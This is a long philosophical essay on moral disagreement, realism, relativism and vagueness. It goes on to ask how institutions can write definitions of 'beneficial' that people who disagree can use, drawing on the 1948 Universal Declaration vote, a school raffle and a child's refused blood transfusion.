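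This design is closer to what the question requires, though the students might still have disagreed about something the researchers did not ask about, such as whether the deception would stay secret. Fitzpatrick points out that both groups seemed to value the man's liberty and the peace of the town, but disagreed about which should take priority. He thinks this is arguably less of a problem for moral realism than a disagreement about basic values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral thesis, rejects a similar attempt to explain away disagreements by appealing to shared values.

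### Had the participants thought about it?

Fitzpatrick has a more general reply to Doris and Plakias. The people in these studies mostly gave quick judgements absorbed from their communities. Many realists expect agreement from people who use a method called reflective equilibrium, not from people making quick judgements like these. In reflective equilibrium, a person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident in and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other. She also considers rival views and tries to fit her moral beliefs with her other beliefs, including scientific ones. The employers who answered the letters probably hadn't done this, so their disagreement doesn't show whether they would still disagree if they had.

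Stich argued that people who begin with different judgements will usually end with different ones, because the method mostly tidies up what they already think. Fitzpatrick answers that a demanding version might force people to revise their judgements a great deal. But he admits that the method's defenders haven't described it precisely enough for anyone to tell, and he doesn't claim that reflection would settle these disputes. His reply also weakens arguments from agreement. If people condemn theft only because their neighbours do, their agreement is no better evidence of careful reasoning than the southerners' views on honour. People who do reason about a moral judgement often look only for reasons to support it.

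It is also unclear which influences we would have to remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think emotions distort moral judgement, while others think emotions can help us notice what matters. A southerner's anger at an insult could be a bias to correct or a response to a real wrong, and someone who assumes it is a bias has already taken the northerner's side.

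The judges in the Innsbruck film case came closer to Fitzpatrick's conditions than the employers who answered a letter did. They had the same evidence, applied the same legal test and wrote down their reasons, and still disagreed. But they were deciding how much discretion a treaty gave Austria, so a judge could have voted to uphold the seizure while thinking it was a mistake.

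## Whether disagreement shows that there is no right answer

Many ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible, and hardly anyone thinks so now. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that this disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer about slavery, because the Greeks may have been wrong. To rule that out, we would have to assume that societies never make moral mistakes, which a moral realist has no reason to accept.

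Enoch thinks many people reject realism because it seems arrogant to tell another society that it is wrong. But the risk of arrogance is only a reason to be careful about what we say, and doesn't show that there is no right answer. For example, a battle has a correct date even if a guest is too polite to correct her host about it.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

A better argument starts from the causes of moral disagreement. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (not Gerry Mackie, who compared genital cutting to foot-binding) presented it in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) and called it the argument from relativity. Philosophers often set it out in three steps:

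1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. Different ways of life explain this variation better than the idea that people are perceiving objective moral facts, most of them badly.
3. So there are probably no objective moral facts.

Mackie used the example of monogamy, claiming that people approve of it because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mackie's “Moral Skepticism”*, 2019).

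J. L. Mackie didn't think disagreement alone shows that there is no right answer. Scientists disagree too, but he thought they did so because they had too little evidence and had to speculate. He found that explanation implausible for disagreements about monogamy. In the abridged text in Gensler, Spurgin and Swindal's *Ethics* (2004), he also suggests that reformers, who reject some of their own society's rules, are usually extending rules it already has to make them consistent.

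Mackie is usually interpreted as holding an error theory of morality, though *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* challenges this interpretation. According to this theory, people who call torture wrong mean to state a fact that holds whatever anyone wants, but there are no such facts, so what they say is false. Mackie didn't think this gave people a reason to stop caring about torture. He gave less weight to the argument from disagreement than to the argument that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

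Philosophers disagree about how the argument from relativity is supposed to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* presents it as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a claim because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement gives a reason to doubt this reading. Even if people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, monogamy may still be objectively right or wrong. Mackie's explanation is compatible with both, so step 3 doesn't follow from it.

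We may still be able to draw the weaker conclusion that we can explain why people hold their moral views without assuming any moral facts. Suppose a man believes there is life on Mars only because of films he watched as a boy. We learn nothing about Mars from this, but we should stop treating his belief as evidence of life there. Similarly, Mackie's explanation might remove a reason to believe in moral facts without giving us a reason to deny them.

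Disagreement is evidence against moral facts only given another premise, such as that if moral facts existed, people would tend to agree about them in good conditions. A realist could answer that nobody can discover these facts, but few realists want to defend a morality that nobody can know. Most try instead to explain the disagreement in other ways.

### Different circumstances and different beliefs

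Two societies that disagree about polygamy may each be right about what suits its own conditions. Suppose war has killed half the young men in one society, where a woman can't easily support herself alone, while the other has equal numbers of men and women. Both might believe that marriage customs should give as many people as possible a secure home, and still reach opposite conclusions.

Mackie knew this reply and thought it only partly successful. It makes the general principle objectively true, but the rule about polygamy is right only because of how things happen to be. He also thought that people often judge an act good or bad because it strikes them that way, without deriving the judgement from a general principle. That seems to describe many of the Brazilians who objected to cleaning a toilet with a flag. The reply also doesn't help when both sides are judging the same act in the same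 place, as when the judges in Cologne and a boy's parents disagreed about his circumcision.

Realists also point out that many moral disputes depend on non-moral facts, as the dispute over bird flu research does. Enoch agrees that this explains much moral disagreement, but finds it hard to believe that it explains all of it. He doubts that a Nazi would accept human rights just by learning that Jews feel pain and humiliation as other people do.

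### Self-interest

People also have self-interested reasons to reject some moral conclusions. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away most of what they own to relieve famine, and that failing to do so is almost as bad as murder. Nearly everyone rejects this. Enoch observes that even if Singer and Unger were right, we would expect most people to disagree with them, because accepting their view would mean giving up almost everything or admitting to being a terrible person.

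This explanation fits the history of slavery. Enoch says it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. The same explanation may apply to Mackie's example. People don't like to discover that they have been living badly, so their moral views tend to suit the lives they already lead, whether or not those views are true. People seldom have anything to lose by accepting the right answer in arithmetic, and they disagree much less about it. They argue more about biology when it threatens their religious beliefs.

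Self-interest can't explain every dispute, though. A brother and sister who disagree about what to tell their dying father may have the same things to gain or lose. Even when self-interest does influence a dispute, we can't use it to determine which view is correct, since a person can hold a true belief for selfish reasons. A slave who says slavery is wrong is right, even though he has a strong interest in being believed.

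### Is ethics too young?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit suggested that it was too early to give up on agreement in ethics, because people had only recently begun to study it without religious constraints.

This is a reason not to treat today's disagreements as permanent, but a weaker reason to expect agreement. Non-religious moral argument goes back at least to Aristotle, though few people have been able to spend their working lives on it. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, mentions the worry that philosophers seem no closer to agreeing about ethics than they were in Socrates' day. A realist can point out that people now agree that slavery is wrong, but would need more examples to show that agreement is growing across ethics.

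Disagreement among philosophers is particularly hard for realists to explain, because philosophers have had time to examine their assumptions and hear the objections. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* suggests that philosophers disagree about what we have reason to do because they have different evidence. This is plausible for people who have read different books and lived different lives, but less so for two colleagues who have taught the same arguments for thirty years.

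### Two answers to the same sum

Enoch imagines two people, Joan and John, working separately on a complicated arithmetic problem. Both are intelligent, sober and careful, but they get different results. We would think at least one of them had made a mistake, even if we couldn't find it, rather than conclude that the problem has no answer. This is because we already believe that an arithmetic problem has only one correct answer.

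He then imagines Dana, who thinks the state should ban certain drugs, and Dan, who thinks it should not. A critic of realism may say that neither has made a mistake, so there can be no fact for them to be right or wrong about. But a realist can treat Dana and Dan like Joan and John and conclude that one of them must have made a mistake. The critic can't assume that both have reasoned faultlessly, because that is part of what the critic and the realist disagree about.

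This argument helps someone who is already a realist more than someone who is undecided. Enoch accepts that, for an undecided person, apparently faultless disagreement has some weight against realism. Joan and John can also compare their work line by line and will usually find the error, while Dan and Dana have no comparable way to check their reasoning.

Scientists can disagree for decades, but they often agree about what evidence would settle the matter, and in many moral disputes there is no such agreement. Doctors who disagreed about how to treat children's broken wrists could run a trial. Nobody knows what trial would show whether it is wrong to prick a baby girl if the prick does her no lasting harm. That doesn't prove there is no right answer, but it makes the comparison with science less reassuring for moral realists, who think there is one.

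### Philosophers disagree about this too

Disagreement might give us a reason to be less confident even if there is a right answer. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we don't know that a moral claim is true if someone denies it and we have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that we are. She applied this to controversial subjects such as capital punishment and eating meat. We could still know that pain is bad, because almost everyone agrees about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some research has found clear majorities among experts on several controversial questions, so McGrath's argument may apply to fewer of them than she thought.

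McGrath's principle resembles conciliationism, the view that we should suspend judgement, or at least become much less confident, when an equally capable person disagrees with us. Sampson replies that equally capable philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so anyone who follows it should stop being confident that it is true. David Christensen, who favours the view, accepts that philosophers can't at present be confident of it, but says it may still be true. Adam Elga suggests that conciliationism should apply to every belief except the belief in conciliationism. Sampson answers that this defence relies on claims that are controversial too.

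Other realists make a similar charge against arguments that there are no moral facts. Russ Shafer-Landau argues that if unresolvable disagreement about a subject showed that it had no truths, there would be no truth about whether people ever act freely or whether numbers exist. There would also be no truth about whether moral facts exist, so the argument from disagreement would undermine its own conclusion.

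This objection is strong against anyone who thinks endless disagreement always means there is no truth, but weaker against Mackie, who made a claim about where moral disagreement in particular comes from. Monogamous people may approve of monogamy because they live that way, but it's hard to think of a way of life that would make someone believe in numbers. If Mackie is right about what causes moral disagreement, he can treat ethics differently from other parts of philosophy. But then his argument depends mostly on those causes and much less on how widely people disagree.

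### What people are doing when they disagree

Suppose Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it isn't. Theories of moral judgement differ on what Jane is doing when she says this and on whether she and Eric can both be right.

| Theory | What Jane is doing | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | stating a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | No |
| Error theory | trying to state such a fact, though there are none | No, and Eric is also mistaken if he means that morality permits it |
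| Simple subjectivism | reporting that she disapproves of eating meat | Yes |
| Simple relativism | saying that eating meat breaks her society's rules | Yes, if they come from societies with different rules |
| Non-cognitivism | expressing disapproval, without stating a fact | Neither is stating a fact |

G. E. Moore objected to simple subjectivism in 1912. As Boston Review explains, someone who answers "Stealing is wrong" with "No, it isn't" is denying what the first person said. But if Jane says eating meat is wrong and means only that she disapproves of it, and Eric says it isn't wrong and means only that he doesn't disapprove, each can believe everything the other says. Simple subjectivism therefore implies that they don't disagree, though they plainly seem to.

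Some relativists hold that moral claims describe the code of the speaker's society. Kagan notes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that on this view there are moral facts, but they depend on each society's code. The view can explain disagreement within a society, because two people who share a code can contradict each other about what it permits. But it implies that people from different societies can't contradict each other. If a Swede called Senegal's law on homosexuality unjust and a Senegalese minister called it just, each might be describing their own code correctly.

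Simple relativism also implies that reformers who oppose their society's values are wrong, including a Virginian who condemned slavery while most of his neighbours accepted it. Gensler and colleagues add that most people belong to several groups with different values, such as a country, a religion and a profession, so it isn't clear which group's approval would count.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a more careful relativism. He compared right and wrong to motion, since an object can be moving relative to one thing and at rest relative to another. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that when we say someone ought to have acted differently, we assume they share certain motives with us. It therefore sounds odd, and much too weak, to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews. Harman thought we could still call Hitler evil.

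David Wong believes that more than one morality can be true but that some moral codes are unacceptable. He thinks moralities exist partly to help people cooperate, and a code that made cooperation impossible would fail at that. He answers Moore's objection by saying that people with different standards may both speak truly and still be in conflict, because they want incompatible things to happen. For example, a family and a doctor may each be right by their own standards about whether to tell a patient his diagnosis, but the hospital can't both tell him and keep it from him.

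Non-cognitivists think this kind of conflict is the essential part of a moral disagreement. They hold that a moral judgement is an attitude, such as a desire or a dislike, rather than a belief about a fact. Charles Stevenson gave the example of two people who plan to have dinner together. One wants to go to a restaurant with music and the other doesn't. They may agree about every fact about the restaurant and still disagree about where to eat.

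This explains why people argue about ethics even when they use moral words very differently. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary and a group of cannibals who all use "good" to praise people, but praise different kinds of people. They seem to disagree about what sort of person to admire, even if they share no description of a good person. Realists can accept that the two sides' attitudes clash, but they have to explain how both sides can be talking about the same property.

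Non-cognitivists have difficulty explaining what "wrong" means in sentences that don't express disapproval. Jane might wonder whether eating meat is wrong. She might also say that if eating meat is wrong, then buying it is wrong too, without disapproving of either. Non-cognitivists have proposed several explanations, some of them highly technical, but none has won general agreement.

So Moore's objection is a good objection to simple subjectivism and to the kind of relativism on which moral claims just report a society's rules. It doesn't refute Wong or the non-cognitivists, who explain the conflict differently. But it doesn't support them over realists, since a realist can say that people in a moral dispute have both conflicting beliefs and conflicting attitudes.

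### Borderline cases that may have no answer

A moral realist could accept that borderline cases have no right answer while clear cases do. Enoch's version of realism, for example, requires only that some moral truths are objective.

Tom Dougherty discusses an example in *Vague Value* (2014). If you can save either your friend or a few strangers, you may save your friend, but you may not save her at the expense of a very large number of strangers. No exact number seems to mark the limit. We can use this to construct a puzzle:

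1. You may save your friend rather than two strangers.
2. If you may save her rather than a certain number of strangers, you may also save her rather than that number plus one.
3. So you may save her rather than a million strangers.

Applying step 2 enough times leads to a conclusion that is very hard to accept. Someone who accepts step 1 therefore has to reject step 2, even though adding or removing one stranger never seems to change what you may do.

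One solution is that there is a sharp line but nobody can know where it is. Perhaps it is permissible to save your friend instead of 41 strangers, but not instead of 42. In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson defends this view of vague words in general. He thinks the exact meaning of a word such as "tall" depends on how people use it, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. If they had used it slightly differently, the line would have been somewhere else. Anyone who guessed the line correctly would be right only by luck, and so wouldn't know where it was.

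This view has the advantage of preserving the ordinary logical rule that a statement is either true or false. But it seems strange that one more stranger could turn a permissible choice into a wrong one, and that a person who knew every other fact about the case could never find out that it had. Williamson's explanation of our ignorance also suits "tall" better than "wrong", because the boundary of tallness plausibly depends on how people use the word, and a realist denies that what you owe to strangers depends on how people use "wrong".

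Others think the indeterminacy is real, so for some numbers of strangers there is no fact about whether you may save your friend. Shafer-Landau argued in the 1990s that a realist can accept this. Miriam Schoenfield goes further in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), arguing that if a robust kind of realism is true, neither imprecise language nor ignorance can explain moral vagueness, so the vagueness must belong to morality itself.

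People who believe in real indeterminacy still need to say what is wrong with step 2. A common answer is that there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and wherever we draw it, one more stranger makes the difference. Step 2 is therefore false, even though no particular number is the correct limit. This answer also has the odd result that there is a last permissible number, although no number is definitely the last. It is also unclear where the borderline cases begin.

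Both views have difficulties, but real indeterminacy seems more plausible to me in ethics because it doesn't require a duty that nobody could discover even with all the facts. Which view is right makes little practical difference to a hospital or legislature that needs a cutoff. Either way, it has to choose one and can't claim to have found the exact point where the right answer changes.

Some choices may also lack a right answer because the values involved can't be compared precisely. Suppose a dying man can have three months at home or five in hospital, and neither seems better. If the options were exactly equal, one more day of life in hospital would make hospital the better choice. If it wouldn't, the options aren't equal, even though neither is better.

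### Why hard cases don't discredit clear ones

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have pointed out that the moral questions people argue about most fiercely are often not the ones that seem vague. This makes it harder for realists to explain those disputes as borderline cases that have no right answer. If a question had no answer, careful people would probably notice and stay undecided. But few people on either side of the abortion debate think that abortion is neither permissible nor impermissible.

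Enoch adds that if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, people who say it definitely is and people who say it definitely isn't are both mistaken, so we would have to explain two mistakes instead of one. A realist who explained most of the important disputes by calling them indeterminate would also have few definite moral truths left. Vagueness can explain why one person hesitates over a borderline operation, but not much of the conflict over circumcision or assisted dying.

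Borderline cases give us no reason to doubt the clear ones. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but a man with no hair is bald. Likewise, children differ from adults even though there is no sharp line between them. In the series of operations that ran from setting a crooked arm to reshaping a face to suit fashion, we recognised the doubtful ones partly by comparing them with the clearly beneficial ones.

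Disagreement about one contested act can sometimes spread to others. Someone who became convinced that doctors should never operate without the patient's own consent would have to reconsider the case of Suraj, the unconscious man who will lose his leg unless a surgeon removes his infected toe. But most disputes don't spread that far. People disagree about circumcising boys because they disagree about religion, about what parents may decide and about how much a foreskin matters. None of those disagreements gives them a reason to doubt that removing Suraj's toe would benefit him.

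Agreement about a case doesn't prove that the judgement is correct, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. Mackie could also argue that shared moral judgements have the same kind of cause as disputed ones. People who live together need rules against killing one another, so they would probably condemn murder even if there were no moral facts. If he is right, we have a reason to question whether even the clearest moral judgements are objectively true. But that reason comes from his account of why people make moral judgements, and it would be just as strong if there were no borderline cases.

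## Writing a definition that people who disagree can use

Hospitals, charities and parliaments have to decide what to fund, allow or forbid without waiting for philosophers to agree about moral truth, so they need wording that people can apply even if they would justify it differently. The best-known attempt to write such a text for the whole world is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It lists rights rather than benefits, but its drafters faced the same problem because they needed the support of communist, Catholic, Muslim and colonial governments.

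### The Declaration of 1948

In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked writers, philosophers and scientists what they thought about human rights, hoping to find principles that all cultures shared. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits warned that "universal" rights would express European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would help powerful countries dominate weaker ones. But the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir replied that the days of separate civilisations with separate ideas of human rights were "gone for good", according to the UNESCO Courier.

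The journal *American Anthropologist* printed Herskovits's statement that December as a submission from the executive board of the American Anthropological Association. According to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he wrote it in a personal capacity, and it only later came to represent something of an official position. The difficulty with his argument is that if outsiders must respect every culture's standards, they must also respect those of a culture that persecutes some of its own members. In 1999 the association's members reversed its position and adopted a declaration that takes the Universal Declaration as its starting point. The association now accepts a duty to oppose any society that denies people the chance to realise their humanity. It still regards earlier attempts to write down human rights as bound to particular cultures, so it has kept much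 of Herskovits's criticism without his conclusion.

In his introduction to the book of replies that UNESCO published in 1949, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Some later writers claimed that UNESCO's survey had proved that human rights are universal. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale finds this implausible. UNESCO's book contained 30 replies to the survey, and he found another 22 in the archives. UNESCO's book did not mention Herskovits's statement. Even a complete set of replies would have shown only what a few dozen intellectuals thought.

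The governments' votes are better evidence of agreement. On 10 December 1948, 48 of the 58 member states voted for the Declaration, none voted against it, eight abstained and two did not vote, according to the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948). They had first voted on each article separately. Of the 30 articles, 23 passed unanimously, including the bans on slavery and torture, according to the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948). The article on free expression met the most opposition, with 44 votes for and seven against.

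Delegates could still disagree about an article they passed unanimously. The article on marriage gave people the right to marry without restriction based on religion. Egypt's delegate said that his country, like almost all Muslim countries, restricted marriages between Muslim women and people of other faiths, and that it could not ignore those limits. The article then passed unanimously, and Egypt voted for the whole Declaration.

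### Why eight countries abstained

Six of the eight were the Soviet Union, its republics Belarus and Ukraine (which had their own seats), Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, said that rights meant nothing unless a state guaranteed them, and that the text ignored national sovereignty. Yugoslavia's delegate wanted more social rights and protection for national minorities.

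Poland's delegate, Juliusz Katz-Suchy, complained that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not condemn fascism and that no government would have to carry it out. In the record of the United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1948), he says he would have voted for it without hesitation if he had expected it to improve life in the colonies and win black people in Mississippi the vote. His own government was suppressing its opponents, so this was partly propaganda, but he was right that black people in Mississippi were being denied the vote.

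South Africa's delegate objected that the Declaration went beyond fundamental rights by including, for instance, a right to work, and that it would let the General Assembly condemn a country's domestic policies. He also claimed that South African law gave everyone the fundamental rights "without distinction of race". KPBS (2018) instead attributes the abstention to the apartheid government's refusal to accept a text condemning racial discrimination. This is plausible, since the government had won power that May on a promise of apartheid.

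A government's religion did not reliably predict its vote on the Declaration. Saudi Arabia held that some of the rights conflicted with Islamic law, according to KPBS. Its delegate, Jamil Baroody, had complained during the drafting that the authors had mostly considered Western standards. Other Muslim delegates disagreed with him, most of all about the right to change one's religion, and *A Courageous Muslim Voice* (2023) describes the split between Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended the right by quoting the Qur'an, which he said leaves people free to believe or disbelieve. Egypt's delegate worried that the right would encourage Christian missionaries, but he voted for the Declaration anyway.

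### Two test cases

The Declaration combines several ways of writing a text for people who disagree. We can try five of them separately on the same two cases to see what each can do alone.

A school sells 500 raffle tickets at £2 each. The prize is a hamper that cost £200, and the remaining £800 goes to a children's hospice. Most families buy a ticket or two, but one Muslim family objects because it regards the raffle as gambling.

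A four-year-old girl is bleeding after a car crash and will die without a blood transfusion. Her parents, who are Jehovah's Witnesses, refuse to allow it.

A useful definition would tell us whether the raffle and the transfusion are beneficial, or at least who should decide.

### A list of examples

Someone could define "beneficial" by listing clear cases. The list might count curing the sick, feeding the hungry and reporting the news honestly as beneficial, and starting epidemics and running casinos as harmful. For anything not on the list, people have to ask which example it most resembles.

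The raffle is like a casino because buyers stake money on chance, and like feeding the hungry because the money helps people in need. The list doesn't show which resemblance matters more. The transfusion seems easier to classify because it is a way of curing the sick, but the girl's parents could answer that whoever wrote the list was thinking of patients whose families wanted the treatment.

Adding examples to a definition settles only the cases listed. Adding a rule, such as "gambling is harmful when people stake more than they can afford", helps more, but then people have to agree on the rule as well as the examples.

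People can read the words in even a short list differently. In the debate on the Declaration, Bodil Begtrup of Denmark asked delegates to remember that "everyone" meant women as well as men. She had reason to worry, because the French declaration of rights of 1789 had not mentioned women.

### A test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention allows or bans a stock of germs based on what people intend to do with it. A definition of "beneficial" could work the same way.

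The raffle's organisers want to help the hospice, so the raffle passes. But a casino owner who gave 1% of his profits to the hospice could claim the same purpose. The test would then need a rule for mixed motives, or for how much of the money has to reach the cause. The families who buy tickets also have different purposes, since some want to give and others want the hamper.

The test of purpose doesn't help in the transfusion case, because nobody wishes the girl harm. The doctors want to save her life, and her parents want to protect her standing with God, which they believe matters more. The test works for biological weapons because the people applying it already agree that spreading disease is a bad purpose. It can rule out malice, but it can't settle a disagreement between well-meaning people about what is good for a child.

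### The consent of those affected

Under this definition, an act is beneficial if everyone it affects agrees to it. If only the people who buy tickets count as affected, the raffle easily meets it, because nobody has to buy a ticket. But their consent, like any gambler's, is better evidence that the raffle is permissible than that it is beneficial.

If the family that objects also counts as affected, it can veto the raffle. By the same reasoning, a family that disapproves of alcohol could veto a wine tasting. The definition therefore needs a rule about who is affected, and people who disagree about the raffle may disagree about that rule too.

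The girl is too young to consent. If her parents' refusal counts as hers, she will die for a faith she has not chosen, and if it doesn't, she has neither agreed nor refused. We could ask instead what she would want as an adult, but that may depend on who brings her up. She might grow up to think the doctors wronged her if her parents raise her, but she would probably be grateful if she had grown up in another family.

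### A fair procedure

A definition can also leave the decision to a fair procedure, such as a vote or a court hearing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls noted that a fair procedure sometimes makes its result fair, whatever the result is. He gave the example of gambling, where if people freely make a series of fair bets, the final division of the money is fair too. A criminal trial is different, because the defendant is guilty or innocent regardless of the verdict, and even a fair trial can convict an innocent person.

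An honest draw therefore settles who should get the hamper, but not whether the school should hold a raffle. The parents could vote on that after hearing from the family that objects, and most of them would probably accept the result as the school's rule. But parents at a similar school might follow the same procedure and vote the other way. It would be strange to conclude that the same raffle was beneficial in one school and harmful in the other.

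The girl's case is more like the trial. A judge can hear from the doctors, the parents and a lawyer for the child, and everyone may agree that the hearing was fair, but the judge still needs a standard for the decision. Courts usually ask what is in the child's best interests, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

### A minimum that every tradition accepts

The last method counts something as beneficial only if every moral and religious tradition accepts it. Care for dying children passes, but the raffle doesn't, because Islam forbids gambling. The raffle doesn't count as harmful either, since other traditions allow it. The definition may still help the school, because the parents could auction the hamper instead, which would raise money for the hospice without gambling.

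In the girl's case, everyone agrees that her life matters, and Jehovah's Witnesses accept most medical treatment. The doctors and her parents can therefore agree to try anything that might save her without blood. If only a transfusion will work, the doctors have to act while they and her parents disagree.

This method also gives small groups great power over the definition. If one tradition's objection is enough to remove an item, blood transfusions for dying children no longer count as beneficial, because Jehovah's Witnesses object to them, although almost everyone else considers them a clear case. Including whatever *nearly* every tradition accepts would restore transfusions but overrule the Witnesses, who could fairly ask why their view doesn't count.

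### Agreeing for different reasons

Rawls gave the best-known account of how people can share rules without sharing a religion or philosophy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he described an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rule for different and conflicting reasons. A believer might support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless people choose it. A follower of Mill might support it because people live better when they can make their own choices.

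Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so each side tolerated the other only while too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to a shared rule even if their side became stronger, because their own beliefs support it.

Governments seem to have voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 for a mixture of reasons. Zafrullah Khan gave a reason from his own religion for protecting other people's religions, much as Rawls's account requires. Some other governments may have voted for the Declaration mainly because it did not bind them.

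Rawls wrote about the basic political arrangements of a democracy and did not define a good life. His approach suggests that a court could justify a ruling about the girl by arguing that she must survive to choose her own religion, since that argument doesn't depend on any particular faith. Her parents might accept the court's authority for their own reasons and still believe that the transfusion harmed her.

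In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about general principles can often agree on how to decide a case and on a modest reason for the decision. Outside the courts, some people may want to save an endangered plant because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because it might contain a useful drug. They can protect it without settling which reason is right, which saves time and spares people an attack on their deepest beliefs. Similarly, the parents at the school can agree to auction the hamper without agreeing about what, if anything, is wrong with gambling.

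Agreements of this kind give less guidance when a new case comes up. If the school next wants to hold a bingo night, the parents can't appeal to the reason for their earlier decision, because they never agreed on one.

Sunstein also noted that people can agree on a general phrase while disagreeing about what it covers. For example, the first of the 23 Asilomar principles, guidelines for artificial intelligence from 2017, gives the goal of AI research as "beneficial intelligence" without defining "beneficial". According to *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin generally supported the goal but objected that the word means different things to different people and that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative for the engineering association IEEE, liked the word because it would make people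 say whom they wanted to benefit and what they were prioritizing.

### Is a shared minimum too thin?

A definition limited to what everyone accepts may leave out much that matters. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls proposed a short list of human rights that even undemocratic societies should respect, including life, freedom from slavery and some freedom of religion. He left out the rights to free expression and to vote. Critics objected that this gave too little support to dissidents who were demanding both.

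Defenders of a minimal definition can reply that it does not have to contain everything worth having. A country can add its own rules, and a court applying a treaty can allow for differences between countries, as the European Court of Human Rights does with its margin of appreciation. A short list can also be demanding, and any government that enforced bans on slavery and torture would protect many people, whatever its position on gambling.

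This is a good reply if the minimum is only a floor below which no government or institution may go, but not if it is meant to be a complete definition of "beneficial", because that definition wouldn't help with most of the contested cases.

### Does it favour the powerful?

Herskovits feared that a supposedly universal list of rights would serve colonial rulers, and the membership of the United Nations in 1948 gave some grounds for that fear. Most of Africa was under colonial rule, and only four African countries had a vote. Britain, which ruled the largest empire, also persuaded the General Assembly to replace a separate article extending the rights to people in the colonies. The vote was 29 to 17, with ten abstentions. Britain's wording, in Article 2, still covered those people, but less prominently.

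However, less powerful countries also helped write the Declaration. *Islam and Human Rights* reports Susan Waltz's finding that the great powers generally played smaller roles in the later drafting than many less powerful countries did. Brookings' *The Organization of Islamic Cooperation's Declaration on Human Rights* adds that representatives of Muslim states took an active part. Neither point answers the complaint about the colonies, whose people had no representatives of their own.

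A better answer is that people in former colonies, whom the drafters had left out, later used the Universal Declaration against the governments that had ruled them. In 1960, 16 African countries joined the United Nations. That December, the General Assembly demanded an end to colonial rule and called on all states to observe the Declaration. The resolution passed by 89 votes to none, with nine countries abstaining, including Britain, France, the United States and South Africa.

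Support for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights from countries that didn't help write it doesn't show that it would have been the same if they had. In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two binding treaties based on the Declaration, and by then many former colonies had a vote. Both begin with the right of peoples to govern themselves, which the Declaration does not mention.

### Combining the methods

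These methods fail in different places, so a working definition can use several of them. A hospital might adopt four rules:

1. Treatments that cure or relieve illness at a reasonable risk count as beneficial, and the hospital publishes a list of clear examples.
2. An adult who understands a treatment may refuse it, whether or not it would benefit her.
3. If a patient is too young to decide, the hospital counts her survival as a benefit, even if her family disagrees.
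4. A panel that includes patients and people from local religious communities advises on other disputes and publishes its reasons.

If the hospital's charity wanted to hold a raffle, the panel would hear the objections and might suggest an auction instead. Under the third rule, the doctors would ask a court to let them give the girl blood.

That rule sides against her parents, and any rule for such a case would have to take a side. But writing it down lets other parents who disagree learn about it and argue against it before their own child needs a transfusion.
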